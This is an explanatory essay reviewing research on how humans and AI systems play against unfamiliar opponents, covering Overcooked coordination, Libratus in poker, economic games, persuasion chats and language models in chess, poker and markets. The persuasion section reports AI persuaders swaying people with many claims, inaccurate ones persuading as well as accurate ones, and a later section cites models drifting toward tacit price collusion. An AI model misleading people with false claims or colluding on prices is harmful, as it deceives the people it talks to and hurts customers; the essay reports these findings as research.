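In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soup, which requires putting onions in the pot, fetching a dish and serving. *PopGen* (2026) paired a self-play agent with partner programs that each did only part of this work, and the agent failed to do the rest. In 50 episodes with a partner that fetched dishes and served soup but never touched an onion, it put no onions in the pot. An agent trained with a varied population put in about five per episode with the same partner. With a partner that filled the pot but never served, the self-play agent picked up a dish 22 times per episode and served nothing.

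These partners exaggerate the problem, since people rarely refuse half the job so stubbornly. But agents trained separately do develop different habits in the same kitchen. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, looked at what a group of self-play agents did when standing just below a pot with an onion. Some preferred to use the pot, and others walked left.

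Their remedy used no human games. They first trained many self-play agents across randomly generated kitchens and kept copies from different stages of training, so the group included clumsy partners as well as skilled ones. A new agent then learned to work with all of them and to predict what would happen next in the kitchen, which requires anticipating the partner. In short games with 73 people recruited online, the new agent scored higher than five other agents in two kitchens it had never trained in. Participants also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. Plain self-play wasn't among the five, so this test doesn't measure how much worse a plain self-play agent would have done with people.

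In a simpler task, where two agents must meet at one of two goals, Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of training with varied goal locations and training with varied partners. An agent that had practised with many locations but only with itself did well in new locations. When both the locations and the partner were new, it earned about half as much as the agent trained with varied partners, so practice in many locations did not make up for the lack of varied partners.

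Other recent studies support this. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent that identifies its partner's type and adapts during the game, and reports good results with people. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), practice with varied, imperfect partners improved agents' scores with people and reduced collisions in the kitchen. Agents still generally scored lower with people than with other agents. The researchers attribute this gap to differences in the participants' experience with Overcooked, which would mean that it partly reflects skill.

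### When an agent needs human games

Human games can teach an agent how to play well and what other people will do. They help an agent start learning to play well, but later they limit it. DORA beat top players at two-player Diplomacy without them, just as AlphaGo Zero had surpassed its human-trained predecessors at Go. However well an agent plays, though, it still needs human games to learn what people will do. If two alliances are equally good, it can't work out from the rules which one its neighbours expect.

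An agent needs information about its partners, and human games are only one source of it. Overcooked has few sensible ways to divide the work, so a varied group of artificial partners may include one that plays much as a person does. Training with such a group is much less promising for Diplomacy, where even two runs of the same program failed to work together, and the group would have no hope of inventing English. The more conventions would work, the more an agent needs evidence of which ones people use.

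That evidence can go out of date. Gray and colleagues warned that people might start copying a successful bot and others might then learn to exploit its style. Go professionals changed their openings within a few years of getting strong programs to practise with. If Diplomacy players did the same, an agent anchored to games from before the change would be fitted to an outdated style of play.

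## People against machines in poker, economic games and persuasion

A program that has never seen human play can misjudge what people will do, as DORA did in Diplomacy. People can also misjudge machines. A poker player who has spent years learning how others bluff may look for habits that a program doesn't have, and someone chatting online may take a message full of facts as a sign that the writer has studied the subject.

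### Libratus against four professionals

In January 2017, four professional poker players played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. The game was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which all four specialised. Each player gets two private cards, and the players share five more. There are four rounds of betting, and a bet can be as large as the player's remaining chips. Two of the four had already faced Claudico, an earlier program from the same group, in a match that the humans won, according to Communications of the ACM.

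Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that Libratus finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, or about $14.70 a hand. The big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand, was $100, so the professionals lost 0.147 big blinds a hand, compared with the 0.75 they would have lost by folding every hand.

Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, report a p-value of 0.0002, which means that equal players would very rarely produce such a lopsided result. That p-value implies a standard error of about 0.04 big blinds a hand. Luck matters so much in poker that after 1,000 hands the standard error would have been about 0.44, three times the margin. The calculation treats the hands as independent and identically distributed, which isn't quite right, because Libratus changed during the match and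 the professionals probably did too. But Libratus also beat each of the four professionals individually, so there is little doubt that it was better.

### Why reading the opponent didn't help

Good poker players look for habits in an opponent's betting and exploit them. An equilibrium strategy has none they can exploit. Suppose a player bets the size of the pot in the last round, holding either an unbeatable hand or nothing. To call, the opponent must risk that amount to win twice as much, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. The opponent then does equally well on average by always calling, never calling or calling half the time.

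Libratus used an approximate version of such a strategy for the whole game. It learned through self-play, without any human games, using a method related to the regret matching in DORA. The full game has about 10^161 decision points, so Libratus first solved a smaller version that allowed only certain bet sizes and treated similar hands in the later rounds as identical. Brown and Sandholm call the result the *blueprint*. From the third round onward, and sometimes earlier, Libratus calculated a more detailed strategy during the hand, constructed so that the opponent could gain little or nothing from the switch, whatever cards they held.

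Libratus barely tried to exploit the professionals' habits, since doing so would have made it exploitable too. It won because they made mistakes that lose even to an opponent who isn't looking for them. An opponent who targeted those mistakes would have won at least as much as Libratus did, so the professionals' exploitability was probably at least 0.147 big blinds a hand. Their skill at exploiting other people's habits was little use against a program that had few. This supports a limited version of the overfitting hypothesis, in which part of an expert's skill stops helping against a new kind of opponent without becoming a handicap.

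Libratus was also designed to be hard to get used to. It could change its bet sizes when it began its detailed calculation in a hand, so its opponents had to keep adapting. Players know from experience which hands are good enough to call a bet of half the pot, but when the bet is an unusual size, they have to work this out at the table.

Nobody measured how much of the margin came from these bets. Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8, previously the strongest poker program, by only 0.063 big blinds a hand, less than half its margin against the professionals. The difference would suggest an unfamiliarity effect if the professionals were at least as strong as Baby Tartanian8, but the match didn't test that.

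### Repairs overnight

Libratus also had a weakness in the first two rounds, where it mostly followed the blueprint and rounded an opponent's bet to the nearest size the blueprint included. Most of those sizes were common in earlier poker programs, so people who bet other amounts could put Libratus in situations the blueprint didn't cover. Rounding $101 to $100 does little harm, but the best reply to $150 may be quite different from the best reply to $100 or $200.

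Brown and Sandholm measured this problem in a small version of poker where they could calculate exploitability exactly. A program that rounded unfamiliar bets was exploitable for 1.465 big blinds a hand, compared with 0.119 for one that calculated a new reply to each bet.

The professionals' choice of bet sizes exposed some of these gaps. At the end of each day, Libratus searched for first-round bets that they had often used but that were far from any size in its blueprint. It calculated replies to several of these bets overnight and added those ready by morning to the blueprint. The professionals had no financial reason to share what they found, because $120,000 of the $200,000 prize money depended on how much better each of them did than the worst of the four.

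These repairs make the match a poor test of whether people can overcome unfamiliarity through practice. The professionals faced a slightly different Libratus each day, so they might have had only a few hours to use any weakness they found. KataGo, by contrast, did not change while researchers trained programs to attack it.

Professionals now commonly study with *solvers*, programs that calculate approximate equilibrium strategies for situations a player enters. Players can use them to practise against unusual bet sizes and learn how often to bluff with a particular hand, so Libratus's style should surprise professionals less today. But nobody seems to have measured this change the way Shin and colleagues did for Go, so we can't say how much less they would lose.

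### Playing computers for money

Economists have often had people play the same game against other people and against computers. March's *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019; journal version 2021) reviews 90 experiments with computer players. Most of the computers followed simple rules or equilibrium strategies. March found that people usually play more selfishly against computers than against other people, and closer to what game theory recommends. They also often learn to exploit the computers.

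In a public goods game, for example, each player decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a fund that benefits everyone. Contributing helps the group but costs the contributor. People gave about half as much when the other players were computers whose contributions the researchers had fixed in advance. Giving less made sense, since generosity can't help a computer or persuade it to give more. The same reasoning implies giving nothing, and researchers attribute the contributions people still made to confusion about the game.

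Another habit that persists against computers is generosity in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection leaves both with nothing. People accept low offers from computers much more readily than from other people. Yet they offer computers about as much as they offer people, and they learn only slowly to keep more.

Uncertainty about other people can also make markets less rational. In experimental asset markets, prices often rise far above an asset's value and then crash. March cites a study in which this mispricing fell by half when a single person traded with computers and knew the computers followed the equilibrium strategy. In another study, price bubbles were smaller when people thought computers might be trading, even though none were.

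People don't always beat machines. In a market game with a few competing firms, they beat many simple learning programs but couldn't beat one that imitated successful play. In markets where traders could post and accept offers at any time, more sophisticated programs earned more than people.

Playing against computers can also change how people play against each other. In one bargaining experiment, people moved closer to the equilibrium strategy when they faced computers that used it, and they kept playing that way against people afterward.

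### Guessing two thirds of the average

Many of these experiments told people how the computer would play, but people facing a language model have to guess. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) asked 72 students to play a game in which three players each chose a whole number from 0 to 100. The player closest to two thirds of the group's average won £3, and tied players split the prize. If the choices are 20, 40 and 60, the average is 40, the target is about 26.7, and the player who chose 20 wins.

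The target can't be higher than two thirds of 100, or about 67, so there is no point in choosing a higher number. If everyone realises this, the target can't be higher than about 44. Repeating the reasoning lowers the limit to about 30, and eventually to zero, which is the equilibrium. Most people stop after a step or two, so a player who chooses zero can lose. If the other two players choose 10 and 50, the target is 13.3, and the player who chose 10 wins.

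The students played against each other first and later against ChatGPT and Claude.

| | Against people | Against language models |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice | 29 | 23 |
| Share choosing zero | 4.2% | 15.3% |

Eleven students chose zero against the models. Six of them said the models could work out the equilibrium or would know the game. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize, although splitting a fixed prize leaves the group no better off. Students who had shown strong strategic reasoning in other tasks were more likely to choose zero, but the paper gives inconsistent counts of these students.

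Those expectations were wrong, since ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50. But students who overestimated the models still won the same £3 as someone who predicted the models' choices exactly, because any number from 0 to 49 beats two opponents who choose 50. If the third player chooses 0, for instance, the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50.

The students may also have chosen lower numbers against the models because they had thought about the game for longer by then. When Barak and Costa-Gomes excluded the one session in which this game was the first task, the difference in average choices fell from 6 points to about 4 and was no longer statistically significant.

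People also adjust to human opponents they think are clever. Barak and Costa-Gomes cite an earlier experiment in which people chose lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates. Many of the students who expected the models to find the equilibrium may have treated them as they would clever people.

### Distrust, indifference and good judgment

People may refuse to cooperate with a machine because they expect it to cheat, or because they don't mind cheating it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested these explanations in nine experiments with games that reward cooperation but also tempt players to be selfish. Participants expected AI partners to cooperate but were less willing to cooperate with them than with people. Distrust therefore doesn't explain their reluctance, but indifference to the machine's interests could.

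Indifference is a weaker explanation when a machine acts for someone else. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes research led by Fabian Dvorak on people whose partners could have a language model act in their place. Knowing about the AI damaged trust even though there was still a person on the other side.

*Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of knowing that a partner is a machine from the effect of how it plays. In the experiment, 1,847 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma online. In each round, each player got 90 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 120 and the other got nothing. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability of 0.4, 0.55 or 0.85.

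Participants knew whether their partner was a person, a program that copied moves people had made in similar situations, or a program that maximised its own points. At all three probabilities, they cooperated most with people, less with the copying program and least with the maximising program. Since the copying program's moves came from people, participants must have cooperated less with it mainly because they knew it was a machine. Nobody received the money it won, so they could reasonably care less about its score, but they were wrong if they expected it to cooperate less than a person would.

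With the maximising program, caution was sometimes sensible. Let δ be the probability that the game continues. Suppose the partner is equally likely to defect every time or to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for good. A player who follows the second strategy too can expect

½ × 90/(1 − δ) + ½ × 40δ/(1 − δ)

points, while a player who always defects can expect

½ × [120 + 40δ/(1 − δ)] + ½ × 40/(1 − δ).

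The first total is larger when δ is above 7/12, or about 0.58. The maximising program trained against the copying program and learned to open with cooperation above this threshold and defection below it. Cooperating less with the maximising program therefore made sense at 0.4 and 0.55. At 0.85, two players who always cooperate earn an average of 600 points each, compared with 267 if they always defect. The program always opened with cooperation at that probability, so people who defected against it probably earned fewer points than they could have.

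Other learning programs are less cooperative. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The programs tended to cooperate less than people, especially when cooperation was risky. So someone who knows only that their partner is a learning program has some reason to be cautious, but should be ready to change their mind after a few rounds.

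People don't always act on their beliefs about machines. In a market experiment by Normann and Sternberg (2021), people seemed to expect algorithms to disrupt collusion between firms more than human competitors would. Yet being unsure whether an algorithm was present did not significantly change how much they colluded.

### Persuading people in a text chat

In persuasion, people can face a machine without knowing it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They didn't tell these people whether the persuader was a person or a machine.

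In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The median chat lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each shift relative to a control group that had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, in points |
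|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 6 models | About 12.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the proposals, spent an average of about eight hours on paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Among people who at first opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

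Hackenburg and colleagues then gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters' average effect rose by 1 point, which was not statistically significant.

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied almost instantly. Before coaching, debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' message length and reply speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

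In the last experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. People who had talked to canvassers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, but here they had to persuade by typing.

Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations.

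### Better arguments or weaker defences?

The AI's advantage could be a strength gap, if it argues better, but it could also be an unfamiliarity effect. When a person quickly lists many specific facts, that is some evidence that they know the subject or have prepared. An AI can do this very easily, so a listener who treats the number of facts as a sign of a strong case would trust the AI too much.

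Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaders who made more factual claims were generally more effective, among both people and AI systems. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders. This favours the strength gap explanation, because the AI seems to have made more use of a method that also works for people.

But the number of claims doesn't fully explain the differences in persuasiveness. The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation. The coached debaters were just as persuasive with about 4.6, inferred from the reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%. The unrestricted AI made 37 and was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed AI. The debaters may have chosen better arguments, or listeners may respond differently once there are more claims than a person could type.

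Listeners were also bad at noticing false claims. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and a persuader's share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with whether the listener thought their partner had lied (r = 0.05). A human who made up facts could exploit this weakness too, but it may matter more with machines because people usually have other protections against human liars. *Artificial Influence* (2023) notes that AI systems lack a human persuader's concern for reputation and do not get tired of a conversation.

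Slowing the AI down doesn't settle the question, because the slowed AI gave less information and its style was also less strange. Listeners rated its arguments as weaker, but they also found it more human. A better experiment would vary length and speed separately. If instant replies persuade more than delayed replies with the same text, the extra effect can't come from better arguments. Researchers could also give listeners time to check the claims. If the AI kept its advantage, that advantage would be more likely to reflect the quality of its arguments.

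The most direct comparison would test how easily AI and human debaters persuade listeners, before and after the listeners practise with persuasive AI and learn which of its claims were false. If they became harder for AI to persuade but no harder for debaters, their earlier defences were probably fitted to people. If their resistance to both rose equally, they had just become more sceptical. The test must include feedback because people who believe a false claim may never find out, however many conversations they have, whereas a Go professional can find out within seconds that a move lost three points.

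## Language models facing opponents unlike people

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude learned mostly from human records, so studying them can show whether systems trained this way inherit a fit to human opponents. They often talk to people, but some now also play, trade and negotiate with programs and with each other.

Developers first train these models to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, nearly all of it written by people. This is imitation learning on a far larger scale than AlphaGo's. Then people rate the models' answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Many recent models also practise on mathematics and programming problems where a computer can check the result, and learn to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This last stage rewards any method that gets a correct result, whether or not a person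 would have thought of it.

A model's opponent pool therefore includes both human and nonhuman opponents, most of which the model has read about rather than played. Its training text includes records of real games and game theory textbooks, in which the players are perfectly rational.

### What models expect of their opponents

In the previous section's game, where players guess two thirds of the average, the equilibrium is zero, but people usually guess much higher. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) asked 28 models to imagine playing it against people, against other AI models, or against AI models like themselves, 50 times each. For 21 of the models, the guess depended on the opponent, with a median of 20 against people and 0 against either kind of AI.

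Kim calls this self-awareness, but a simpler explanation is that the models' training data included published accounts of the game, which describe both how people play and what perfectly rational players would do. Twenty is a sensible guess against people, because it wins if the others average about 30. Zero is less sensible against AI models, because if all 28 had played each other with the guesses they gave for AI opponents, the average would have been about 9 and the target about 6. The models overestimated other models, as the students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment did.

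*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 16 versions of the game that economists had already run with people. The table shows average guesses in two 18-player versions, where the models' imagined opponents were undergraduates.

| | Half the average | Two thirds of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the original experiment | 27.1 | 36.7 |
| Approximate target | 13 | 24 |
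| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 22.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 14.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 2.8 |

HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* says that models often play "too smart" and lose. The results only partly support this. Every model guessed lower than the students, but the students had guessed too high. Nine of the ten model averages were closer to the target than the students' average, the exception being Llama's in the two-thirds game. The models never played real people, so nobody knows how often they would have won.

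The models also adjusted to the opponents they were told about. In one version, Claude's guesses averaged 8.5 against people who had scored well on a reasoning test and 27.9 against people who had scored badly. But all five models missed that the lower guess always wins the two-player game, because two thirds of the average is below the midpoint between the two guesses. Zero therefore can't lose, yet the models averaged between 19 and 26 against first-year students. This is weak reasoning about the game, and it would hurt their results against any opponent.

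Models have done worse in the less famous 11–20 game. Each player asks for between 11 and 20 units of money and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) compared models with 108 people who had played the game. It found that all the advanced models except GPT-3.5 mostly chose 19 or 20, which takes at most one step of reasoning, while people reasoned further. This suggests that models' success at guessing two thirds of the average comes partly from descriptions of that game in their training data.

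### Human assumptions and human manners

Models can also learn people's mistaken beliefs about each other. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) had models predict which of two gambles people would choose in 9,831 problems that people had already answered. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble that pays more on average. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule.

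Liu and colleagues suggest that editing may be one cause, because editors remove mistakes from books and articles before a model learns from them. But when people interpret others' choices, they also assume that those choices are rational. In a second task, which involved inferring what someone wants from their choices, GPT-4o's answers correlated with people's at 0.97. The model seems to have learned more about how people expect others to behave than about how people actually behave. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may predict people more accurately.

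Models have also picked up some human bargaining habits. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites several studies in which models reject low offers in the ultimatum game, as people do, unless the researchers tell them to act purely rationally. Refusing an insulting offer can earn a better one next time between people who will meet again, but it only loses money in a single game against a program. Lack of skill is a poor explanation for the refusals, since a short instruction changes the behaviour. But models that reject low offers from everyone are following a human custom where it has no use, rather than showing an unfamiliarity effect.

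### Scripted opponents

In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024), open-source models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against the simplest strange opponent, one that always played rock. They soon predicted that the next move would be rock, but still chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often. That equilibrium strategy was safe, but always playing paper would have won every round. The models had correctly identified the opponent's strategy, so unfamiliarity can't explain the result.

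Later stages of training can make models worse at this kind of play. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) compared models that had only learned to predict text with versions that had been trained further. The further-trained models did worse at rock-paper-scissors across 500 games of ten rounds each. Their moves were more predictable, especially after a win or a tie, which an opponent can exploit.

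Newer models have done much better. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) found that leading models can track an opponent's strategy in repeated rock-paper-scissors more deeply than people do. The failure against the player who always chose rock was therefore a limitation of particular models, not an inevitable result of training on human data.

*Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) comes closer to separating unfamiliarity from weakness. It tested a program that uses a language model to guess what rule its opponent is following, then chooses moves to beat the most promising guess. Like people, the program learned to beat simple opponents but not complex ones. When the researchers told it the opponent's rule, it played almost perfectly against all but the most complex opponent. Generating more guesses of the same kind did not help,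 because the right rule wasn't among them.

The program could use the rule once it had it, so it lacked knowledge of the opponent, as we would expect from an unfamiliarity effect. But the difficult opponents also followed more complicated rules, so they might have been hard to work out even for a player who had met many like them.

Models also improve during long contests. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered them in a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas against classic computer strategies, and their wins and lead both grew with the number of rounds. The models may have been recognising familiar strategies rather than adapting to unfamiliar opponents, since game theorists have written about these strategies for decades. The best known, tit for tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, and a model probably needs only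 a few rounds to recognise it.

### Poker against a self-taught program

Google's Game Arena, run on its data-science site Kaggle, lets models compete in chess, poker and the social game Werewolf. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced a two-player poker tournament in which the models played each other, so it couldn't show how any of them would do against an opponent from outside the tournament. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says that specialised chess engines would beat every leading model "without a doubt".

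In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) tested language models against GTO Wizard AI, a poker program that learned through self-play and approximates an equilibrium strategy. The researchers work for the company that makes the program. Each model played 5,000 hands, and the researchers adjusted the results for luck.

| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI, in big blinds per 100 hands |
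|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | −17.8 |
| Slumbot, a specialised poker program | −19.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 |
| Folding whenever possible | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |

Slumbot won the last annual computer poker championship, in 2018, so the best language models now lose about as much as a former champion program did. Libratus beat four professionals by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Libratus and Slumbot are different programs, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but GPT-5.3's loss is not obviously larger than an expert's.

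Weak play explains these losses better than unfamiliarity does. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so a model loses only by making moves that would also cost it money against a perfect player. Some errors are very basic. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, for instance by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* also found that models misunderstood facts about the game and sometimes acted against their own reasoning.

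The test also misses a weakness that an adaptive opponent could exploit. After an opening bet, GPT-5.3 raised again with only its best hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent who noticed this could fold most hands whenever GPT-5.3 raised. The model's exploitability is therefore probably higher than 0.16 big blinds a hand.

### Chess against random moves and in random positions

A player who picks legal chess moves at random is very strange and very weak, so a model being checkmated by one would be good evidence of an unfamiliarity effect. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against such a player. The 29 models without special training in reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average, but the random player checkmated them in just 2.8%. They lost 72% by failing to follow instructions, for example by repeatedly giving an invalid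 move, and most of the rest were draws.

The results had little to do with how strange the opponent was. One model drew 29 of its 30 games, usually by reaching the move limit, because it couldn't finish off a player who was barely resisting. The best reasoning model, o3 on its medium setting, won every game. But a version of o3 that reasoned less was rated only about 758 against a chess engine, slightly above the average online player.

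Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, varied the position instead of the opponent. They used 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- familiar positions, which appear at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players
- positions reached by ten random moves from each side, none of them in the database
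- positions with pieces placed at random, most of which would never occur in a real game

A strong engine measured each move's loss in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000 centipawns.

| | Familiar | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, average loss | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
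| Claude Opus 4.6, average loss | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The middle column matters most because an opponent who plays strangely creates unusual but possible positions. Both models did much worse in these than in familiar positions.

Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that the unfamiliar positions may also be harder. Their comparison with Lc0, a chess engine that learned through self-play, suggests that this is a serious problem. Lc0's average loss was 3.9 centipawns in the kind of position it handled best and 53.7, about 14 times as much, in the kind it handled worst. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had a loss about 16 times as high in random positions as in familiar ones. Either random positions are harder for everyone, or they are unfamiliar to Lc0 as well, which would make it a poor measure of difficulty.

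The researchers consider illegal moves better evidence, since the rules are the same in every position. This is reasonable, but random placement can also leave a player in check, where most moves are illegal. Also, 14.4% of Claude's answers did not contain a move in the correct notation, and these make up nearly half of the answers the researchers counted as illegal moves.

The models in the table also had to answer with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. When GPT-5 reasoned for longer, its average loss fell from about 51 centipawns to 12 in familiar positions and from about 846 to 299 in random ones. Pleiss and colleagues emphasise the smaller percentage improvement in random positions and conclude that reasoning mainly helps models use what they have memorised. But the absolute improvement was far larger in those positions, so the same results could support the opposite conclusion.

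### An experiment that could separate the two

No published study seems to vary how unfamiliar an opponent is to a language model while holding the opponent's strength fixed. Pleiss and colleagues suggest comparing common and rare positions with the same pieces and the same number of legal moves. That would help control for the difficulty of the positions, but it wouldn't test the effect of unfamiliar opponents.

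A direct test could use two chess programs, one trained to imitate people and one trained through self-play. Researchers would weaken the stronger program until both scored equally against a mixed panel of people and programs. The language model would then play many games against each, choosing from a list of legal moves so that illegal moves couldn't decide the result. If it scored worse against the self-play program, the gap would come from either its unfamiliarity with that program's style or lasting intransitivity.

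Researchers could tell these apart by letting the model read 50 of the self-taught program's games before playing, or 50 of the human-like program's games as a control. Only the first set should reduce an effect caused by unfamiliarity. Language models suit this experiment better than people because a model can start every game with no memory of the previous ones.

Chess experts' performance seems to drop by at least a third of a standard deviation when they face an unfamiliar style, which would lower a player's score against an equal by about ten percentage points. Detecting a drop that size with 80% reliability would take about 400 games against each program. With 30 games against each, researchers could reliably detect only drops of about 36 points or more.

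### When models trade with each other

Companies are starting to build agents that shop and negotiate for people, so both sides of a deal may be language models. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents, and make purchases. The study found that leading models could get close to the best possible result for customers, but only when the search worked ideally. All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer.

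Accepting the first offer is a poor way to buy from any seller, so weak general play is enough to explain this result. But the habit may do more harm in a market of machines. Human sellers take time to reply, and the order of their replies is partly chance, while an automated seller can arrange to be first every time.

Other results depend on the opponent. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) cites evidence that models tend towards tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without agreeing to. Like a convention, this works only while the other sellers do it too, because a newcomer could take their customers by charging less. The paper also cites a study in which people instructed models to negotiate on their behalf. The models often kept to the human norm of an even split, even though no person took part in the negotiation.

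Different models may not share the same conventions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared models from several companies and generations and found that they had become more alike in competitive games but still differed in how they cooperated. Competitive games often have one best way to play, which better models can each find separately, but cooperation often depends on conventions. Two capable models could therefore fail to cooperate, as two DORA agents did in Diplomacy.

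*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 comparisons between models and people, includes a similar result. Models did well in games that reward self-interest but poorly in Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different option.

### Does human data hold models back?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI needs to rely less on people. They predict that new agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience. In mathematics, coding and science, they write, what systems can learn from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*). A system can become as good as people by imitating them, but human data doesn't contain discoveries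 that nobody has made.

They similarly argue that if people rate an action before seeing its consequences, training will discourage good ideas that the raters don't recognise. For example, a rater who shared the commentators' first reaction to AlphaGo's move 37 would have marked it down. AlphaGo Zero is the obvious precedent for their proposal. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the essay to Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, that systems with a lot of computing power and little built-in human knowledge win in the end.

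The main reply is that human data gives models breadth. Silver and Sutton themselves credit it with the "sweeping level of generality" of language models. Few activities besides Go have exact rules, a clear winner and games that take very little computation to simulate. In StarCraft II, AlphaStar did far better with human replays than without them. A system also needs human data to learn the languages and customs of the people who will use it.

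Learning from experience can also leave blind spots, as KataGo's trouble with rings shows. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from the world, including people, so their agents might meet a wider range of opponents than KataGo did. But their argument depends as much on that range as on the amount of experience.

The failures in poker and chess are poor evidence that human data limits language models today. Human game records contain hardly any illegal moves, and experienced poker players rarely misread their own cards, so models are not copying these mistakes from people. A model that makes them has not yet learned everything that human games could teach it.
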